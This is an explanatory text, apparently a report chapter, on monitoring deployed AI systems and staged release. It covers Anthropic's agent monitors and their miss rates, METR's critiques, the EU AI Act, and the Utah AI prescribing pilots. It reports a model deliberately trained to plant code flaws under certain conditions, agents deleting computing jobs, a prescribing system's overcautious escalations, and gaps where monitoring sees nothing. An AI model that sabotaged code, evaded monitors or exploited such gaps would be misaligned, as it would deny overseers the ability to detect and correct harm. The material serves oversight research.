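These figures assume that daily counts vary only by chance. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates can also vary from week to week under a single model, so a real CUSUM would need a higher limit or an adjustment for expected changes in traffic. When the grader changes, the developer also has to run the old and new graders on the same outputs and then restart the CUSUM.

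### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published the most detail on monitoring, mainly about its own staff's use of its models. A pilot risk report from Anthropic (2025) lists informal monitoring by employees, automatic offline monitoring of its coding agent and monitoring of proposed code changes. By April 2026, when Anthropic published a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the offline system had several stages.

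Two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, read the agents' work. The first read the model's reasoning and answers in all traffic from the most common agent software and in 5% of other tool use. The second also read the prompts, and it covered 25% of the tool-using steps from the most common agent software, 0.2% of other internal tool use, and everything the first had flagged. Because this sampling was risk-weighted, Anthropic would have to count each failure from the 25% sample four times and each from the 0.2% sample 500 times to calculate an overall failure rate.

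The monitors flagged about 1% of what they read. A later stage removed 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts, so a million outputs would produce about 10,000 flags, of which about 500 would be left. Software then summarised and ranked what remained, and researchers read around 50 agent transcripts a week.

This monitor's flag rate was 0.3% early in the model's internal use, when Anthropic did not yet let the monitor reason before answering. That change to the monitor could explain a threefold rise in flags that would otherwise look alarming.

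Anthropic's evidence on how many failures its monitoring catches is mixed. The monitor that reads only answers and reasoning flagged 72% of invented examples of misaligned reasoning. To test the later filters, Anthropic planted five bad transcripts in a day's traffic, and the filters picked out four. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also updates the filters regularly without measuring how many more failures they miss. In two real incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage of monitoring flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filters prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

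Monitoring can catch problems that a careful audit misses. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put flaws into code, but only under certain conditions of long-term use. The pre-release audit missed this behaviour, but the monitoring system detected it. Anthropic could see the behaviour only by running the model under those conditions, which customers might do in their first week.

In April, the offline monitoring system didn't cover training or most evaluations, and the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in evaluations. In August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, for which it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It then extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its leading models.

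Human reviewers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which left the faults in place longer than they should have been. A reviewer who has seen 99 false alarms in a row could easily dismiss the hundredth alert even if it is real. Mixing known failures into the queue would show how often reviewers dismiss real problems, and would keep them used to finding some.

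Less is public about OpenAI's coverage, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, examined it in a pilot exercise. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR estimated only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. The oversight density, d, can't exceed those figures. If a monitor read all the eligible traffic and recognised 70% of failures, d would be between 0.53 and 0.66. METR also found vulnerabilities in the system. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

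Fewer than half of organisations in a 2025 survey monitored their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small companies did, according to TRENDS Research & Advocacy's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Part of the reason may be that organisations lack guidance on how to do it. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods.

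### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training.

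They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company left out of the public version. Outsiders therefore can't check this criticism, and anyone who read only the public report would probably overestimate the monitoring.

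If METR is right, monitoring that is good enough for a model with limited abilities may not be good enough for a more capable successor, even if the monitoring's measured sensitivity stays the same.

The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so it assesses an argument and doesn't measure how many failures the monitors miss. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

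Later reviews may be able to go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's, but the reviewers had begun under the older terms. With the new access, METR could in principle sample unflagged outputs itself, which would be much better evidence than a description of the system.

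### Where monitoring sees nothing

Unmonitored traffic produces no flags, so on a chart it looks the same as traffic with no failures. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A simple safeguard is to test every channel daily with a harmless message that should trigger the filter, and to treat a missing flag as a fault.

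Some ways of providing a system limit the developer's ability to monitor it. A business may require that the developer keep no logs of its conversations, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it where the developer can't monitor it. The developer then depends on reports from users, hosting companies and outside researchers, which are subject to the same undercounting that Jalote and Murphy found in ordinary software. The developer also can't withdraw downloaded copies if it learns of a serious failure, so it has more reason to test before release.

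Harm may also appear long after the output. Code written by an AI agent may pass every check that day but contain a security hole that an attacker finds a year later. Bad financial advice can look sensible until the market falls. To learn from such failures, the developer has to keep the logs until the harm appears and have some way to trace the harm back to the logged output. For code, the developer could return to a random sample after six months and look for later repairs.

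Existing monitors may also become less effective. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. The developer therefore needs to measure the monitors' sensitivity again for each new model. Rein adds that developers should treat the systems that record and display an agent's actions as critical to security, since a log is only evidence if the agent can't alter it. He thinks current models are still relatively bad at hiding what they have done.

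### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would object to a stranger reading those conversations. Users who know that someone may be reading may also take their most sensitive questions elsewhere, and the developer would then learn least about the conversations where a bad answer would do the most harm.

The usual reply to privacy concerns is that software does nearly all the reading. How well this protects privacy depends on the number of false alarms. In the earlier example, sending every flag to a person would expose almost 100,000 acceptable outputs a day, and adding the second grader cuts that number to 2,000. A more precise grader therefore protects privacy and reduces the reviewers' workload. The developer can also remove names before anyone reads a conversation, limit who has access, and publish only totals.

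None of this fully answers the objection, because software that reads every conversation and can report it to a person is still a form of surveillance, and a government or a thief could obtain the logs. Deleting logs quickly reduces that danger but makes it impossible to investigate harm that appears later. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most conversations soon and keep flagged ones, plus a small random sample, for longer and under tighter control.

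The random sample is the hardest part to justify, because nearly everyone in it has done nothing to attract attention. The developer could ask for volunteers instead, but their conversations may differ from other people's. It could check for this by comparing how often automatic checks flag each group's conversations, without anyone reading the non-volunteers' conversations.

### What European law requires

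The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, to monitor them after release. As TRENDS Research & Advocacy explains, providers must have a plan for collecting and reviewing data on a system's performance throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents to the national authorities, normally within 15 days. They must report widespread violations within two days, and deaths immediately, or within ten days at the latest.

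The EU changed the dates in 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the main obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3. The duties to monitor systems and report incidents are in chapter IX, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists them as in force since 2 August 2026. But the postponed part includes the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so a provider could argue that the monitoring duties don't yet apply to any system. The safest reading for a provider is that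 the duties exist now and will take full effect from December 2027.

A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk under the Act. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the provider becomes aware of it, so a provider whose monitoring finds nothing has no deadline to meet. The monitoring plan is supposed to prevent this, but TRENDS Research & Advocacy points out that there is no internationally agreed standard for evaluating systems after release. A plan to read 1,000 outputs a month would have about a 99% chance, in a given month, of missing a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

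## Reducing oversight in steps after release

Monitoring usually finds a failure after it has happened, so the number of people affected depends on how widely the developer has released the system by then. In a *staged release*, the developer starts with few users and close checking, then adds users or checks less only if the results support it. If the results are bad, the developer returns to the previous stage.

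### Starting with a few users

Suppose an AI company handles a million conversations a day, and its current model fails in 1 of every 10,000. The company gives a new model to 1% of users, chosen at random, and leaves everyone else on the old one. Both models run on the same days, so a change in what people ask affects both and doesn't distort the comparison.

In nine days, the new model handles 90,000 conversations. If it is as reliable as the old model, it will have about nine failures. The company decides in advance to restore the old model if it counts 15 or more failures. This rule has about a 4% chance of rejecting a model that is no worse than the old one, and a 79% chance of catching one that fails twice as often. Such a model would cause about nine extra failures during the trial, compared with 900 if everyone had received it.

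If the company recognises only 30% of failures, the same comparison takes 30 days instead of nine. The company also has to count failures directly, which OpenAI didn't do when it A/B tested its sycophantic update.

The company also has to decide how quickly to add users. By the 3/m rule, if one stage passes without a failure and the next has k times as many uses, the next stage could still have up to about 3k failures. A tenfold expansion could therefore produce up to about 30 failures, which may be acceptable if they are clumsy wording but not if they are deleted databases.

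### The Utah acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system recommends a treatment. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's rules for three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
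|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No number given | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same three kinds of review and adds the condition that the system has missed no "hard stops". Hard stops are rules that make the system refuse a patient or refer them to a physician, for example for being under 18, being pregnant or having severe acne. The office says a pilot must meet these conditions over "hundreds of cases" before it can leave stage 1, which is more than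 Nolla's 100 patients.

The stages reduce physicians' ability to correct errors before they reduce their ability to detect them. In stage 1, physicians can stop a bad prescription, so both the correction rate and the oversight density are high. In stage 2, they still review every case, but a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week before they do. Most prescriptions go unread only in stage 3. Nolla can therefore learn what happens without advance approval while physicians still review every case.

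### What 100 or 500 patients can show

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, so the 400 patients added in stage 2 could have up to about 12 errors among them. If physicians find no errors in those 400 either, the bound falls to 0.6%, and a later group of 10,000 could have up to 60 errors.

That may be a reasonable risk for these drugs, because Nolla's system can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and patients can message a physician at any time. The same clean record would be weak support for letting an AI system prescribe a drug that kills one in 200 of the patients who are wrongly prescribed it. The Utah Office of AI Policy likewise asks for more evidence when an error would do more harm or be harder to undo.

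But Nolla can move on with 95% agreement, so physicians could disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions. The upper bound on the disagreement rate would then be about 10%. On 100 cases, a system with a true disagreement rate of 7% would have a 29% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 4%, which meets the standard, would have a 21% chance of failing. On 500 cases, the 7% system's chance of passing falls to about 5%.

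The record on hard stops is probably much weaker than it looks. If only five of the first 100 patients have a condition that should stop the system, catching all five is consistent with missing up to 45% of such patients. Waiting for more of these patients would take a long time, so it makes more sense to test the system on invented cases. Utah's plans allow for this, because outside auditors are supposed to stress-test the safeguards.

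Some harm will also take longer to appear than the stages last. A reaction that usually starts in the third month of treatment wouldn't show up in a four-week stage, even one with 10,000 patients.

Suppose that in stage 3 the system issues 5,000 prescriptions a month and makes a harmful error in 1 of 1,000. Physicians would review 500 prescriptions, and the chance that at least one of those contains a harmful error is about 39%. They would be more likely to catch errors if patients reported side effects, since physicians review all of those cases. A useless prescription that causes no reaction might go unnoticed for months.

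### What counts as agreement

An earlier Utah pilot shows how much the 95% figure depends on its definition. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in the first five months the first physician to review each recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. When that physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The system would therefore meet a 95% rule only if the second physician's approvals counted.

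Counting a case as correct if either physician approves it is generous. Physicians disagree with each other, so some of the 9% probably weren't errors, but a second reviewer who sees only the disputed cases can raise the score but not lower it. A fairer check would also send the second reviewer some cases that the first had approved. The physicians were Doctronic's own, and the state has started an independent review.

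In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still approving every prescription renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether the later phases will be safe, because the board was worried about the system approving renewals by itself.

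Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of drugs. If there were ten equally common groups, Doctronic could have met the old rule with only about 25 renewals in each. For a single group, 25 renewals without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 11%, compared with 1.2% for 250.

### An acceptance chart

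Testing a fixed number of cases can be wasteful if the system is clearly good or clearly bad. Musa and Ackerman describe a chart for deciding whether to accept software from a supplier. The tester updates the chart at each failure, then accepts the software, rejects it or continues testing.

In Musa and Ackerman's example, the target is 0.1 failures per hour of processor (CPU) time. The tester multiplies the CPU time at which each failure occurs by the target, which gives the number of failures expected by then if the software exactly meets the target. They allow a 10% risk of a wrong decision in either direction and use a "discrimination ratio" of 2.

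The usual formula for such charts compares two possibilities, that the software just meets the target and that it fails twice as often. After k failures and a normalised time T, the second possibility makes the results more likely than the first by a factor of

2ᵏ × exp(−T)

With 10% risks, the tester accepts the software when this factor falls to 1/9 and rejects it when the factor reaches 9. The tester therefore accepts the software once T reaches 2.2 + 0.69k and rejects it if the k-th failure comes before T = 0.69k − 2.2.

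| Failure | CPU hours | Normalised time (T) | Time needed to accept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.9 | Continue |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6 | 3.6 | Continue |
| 3 | 62 | 6.2 | 4.3 | Accept |

The first two failures come slightly sooner than expected and leave the factor close to 1. The third comes 46 hours later, and by then the results are about 62 times as likely if the software meets the target. By this formula, the tester could have stopped even earlier, at about 36 hours.

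Using the chart, a tester would accept a prescribing system with a target of one error in 100 patients after about 220 patients without an error. Each error would add about 69 patients to that number, and four errors among the first 57 patients would be enough to reject the system. The tester can check the results after every patient because the formula allows for repeated checks.

Accepting the system wouldn't prove that it meets the target. After 220 patients without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1.4%. The chart shows only that the results fit the target rate much better than a rate twice as high. This conclusion assumes that the cases are typical and that nobody changes the system along the way.

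### Adding a modest belief to the evidence

People who run a pilot usually have some reason to think the system is good, such as earlier tests or a simple design. They can combine this evidence with the pilot's results using conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only one modest belief about the system and assumes the worst about the rest.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), worked out what this means for the next use of a system. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y. Before any testing, the worst case is that the rate is exactly y if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong. The chance that the next use fails is then at most

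x + y − xy

The doubt x usually makes up most of this sum. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 from belief alone, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Testing helps quickly at first, because a system that always fails can't pass even one test. After n tests without a failure, the worst case is a rate z that is high enough to matter but low enough to have a fair chance of passing all n:

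[(1 − x) y (1 − y)ⁿ + x z (1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x (1 − z)ⁿ]

The assessor chooses the z that maximizes the chance of failure. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, the expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure is about 1.05% before testing and 0.057% after 50 tests without a failure.

Here is the same calculation for a prescribing system, if the expert's claim is that at most 1 in 1,000 prescriptions is wrong:

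| Confidence in the claim | Before any patients | After 100 clean | After 500 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.1% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 0.38% | 0.16% |

These figures are much lower than the 3% and 0.6% bounds, but unlike the bounds, they depend on a belief. Each is the worst-case chance that the next prescription is wrong, given the stated belief. A regulator who sees no reason to be 90% or even 50% confident has no reason to accept the lower figures.

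However long the test runs, this method never gives a figure below the expert's original claim, which is 0.1% here. The figure can go lower if the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts could more comfortably believe that a very simple system has no faults than that a complex one fails extremely rarely.

They also warn that the worst case for one prediction isn't the worst case for another, so someone who wants to know the chance that the next 10,000 prescriptions will all be correct has to redo the calculation for that question.

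### Evidence counted in miles

Exposure for self-driving cars can be measured simply, as distance driven. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. That figure follows from the 3/m rule and a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

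A commercial service can cover that distance much sooner than a test fleet, but it has to carry passengers before the evidence is complete. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January of that year. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than expected from human drivers in the same areas.

That is good evidence about serious crashes as a group but weak evidence about deaths alone. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have averaged about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet could have none and still be more dangerous than human drivers. A company can therefore have enough evidence on one measure to justify expanding long before it has enough on another.

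The software also changes as the miles add up. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives 12 million miles. Human drivers would average 0.13 deaths over that distance, so no single version would drive far enough to provide useful evidence about deaths. The company has to argue that some of the evidence from older versions still applies.

### Whether evidence survives an update

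Littlewood and Strigini explain that such an argument can work when an engineer replaces one weak part of a trusted product, tests the new part separately and leaves everything else alone. If a simple model of the product shows that improving the part improves the whole, the old record is still some evidence that the new version is reliable.

The argument that fixing faults makes a system more reliable can fail even for machines, because strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that wasn't built for it. It is weaker still for software. Littlewood and Strigini report that the reliability of some large systems stops improving after a long history of fixes, and that the next fix is as likely to reduce it as to improve it.

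The argument mostly fails for a retrained language model, but it can still work for separate software around the model. If Nolla updates the model but not the code that rejects patients under 18, the old evidence about that check probably still applies. The old evidence may not apply to a rule that rejects patients with severe acne if the rule depends on a model's rating of the face scan, because a new model might rate the same acne as mild.

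A developer can measure how much the new version's decisions have changed by running it on old cases. Suppose Nolla has 500 stored cases that physicians have already reviewed, and the new version makes the same decision in 480 of them. Physicians would need to review only the other 20. If all 500 decisions were the same, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate on similar patients had risen by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. That would support restarting at stage 2, but it wouldn't show how well the new version handles new kinds of patient.

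Small adjustments can matter as much as a new model. Doctronic's system declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, its co-chief executive, said the company could tune the system to approve more. If the 31% applied to all the declined cases, tuning could change about 9% of all requests from refusals to approvals. The 91% agreement rate wouldn't apply to those renewals, because it was measured on cases that the more cautious system approved.

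Frequent updates can also keep a pilot in its first stage indefinitely. If a company treats 100 patients a month and restarts its count with every monthly update, it can never show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, even if it sees no failures. It can update less often, or run the new version alongside the old one without using its output until there are enough cases to compare them.

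### Returning to closer checking

Utah has set some triggers in advance for restoring oversight. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires companies to report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The system must then stop prescribing by itself, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. A single event is enough to require this, which makes sense for failures that should almost never happen.

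For common failures, such a strict rule would cause too many false alarms. Suppose physicians review 500 prescriptions a month and normally disagree with 4%. If the pilot returned to full review whenever they disagreed with more than 5%, chance alone would trigger a return about one month in ten. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) alarm, based on several months of results, would be more reliable.

Changes such as a model update, a new drug, a new group of patients or a new tool for an agent should bring back closer checking before anything goes wrong, because the old results no longer describe the system people are using. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to the services in Nolla's proposal. Changing the proposal takes a written amendment signed by all parties, so Nolla can't start treating eczema just because the acne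 results are good.

A sudden fall in referrals to physicians should also prompt a check, even if complaints fall too. The system may have become better at handling difficult cases, or it may have stopped recognising them. Utah says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer patients.

Returning to an earlier stage requires reviewers as well as rules. If Nolla's system issued 5,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would read 500 in stage 3. In stage 1, two physicians review each prescription, so going back to it would require 10,000 reviews a month, 20 times as many. Without enough physicians, Nolla would have to turn patients away or make them wait. A developer should therefore expand use only as far as it has the reviewers to resume closer checking, or be willing to switch the system off.

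The developer also has to keep the old version working. Restoring it limits further harm but doesn't undo harm already done, so Nolla would still have to find and contact everyone who had received a bad prescription.
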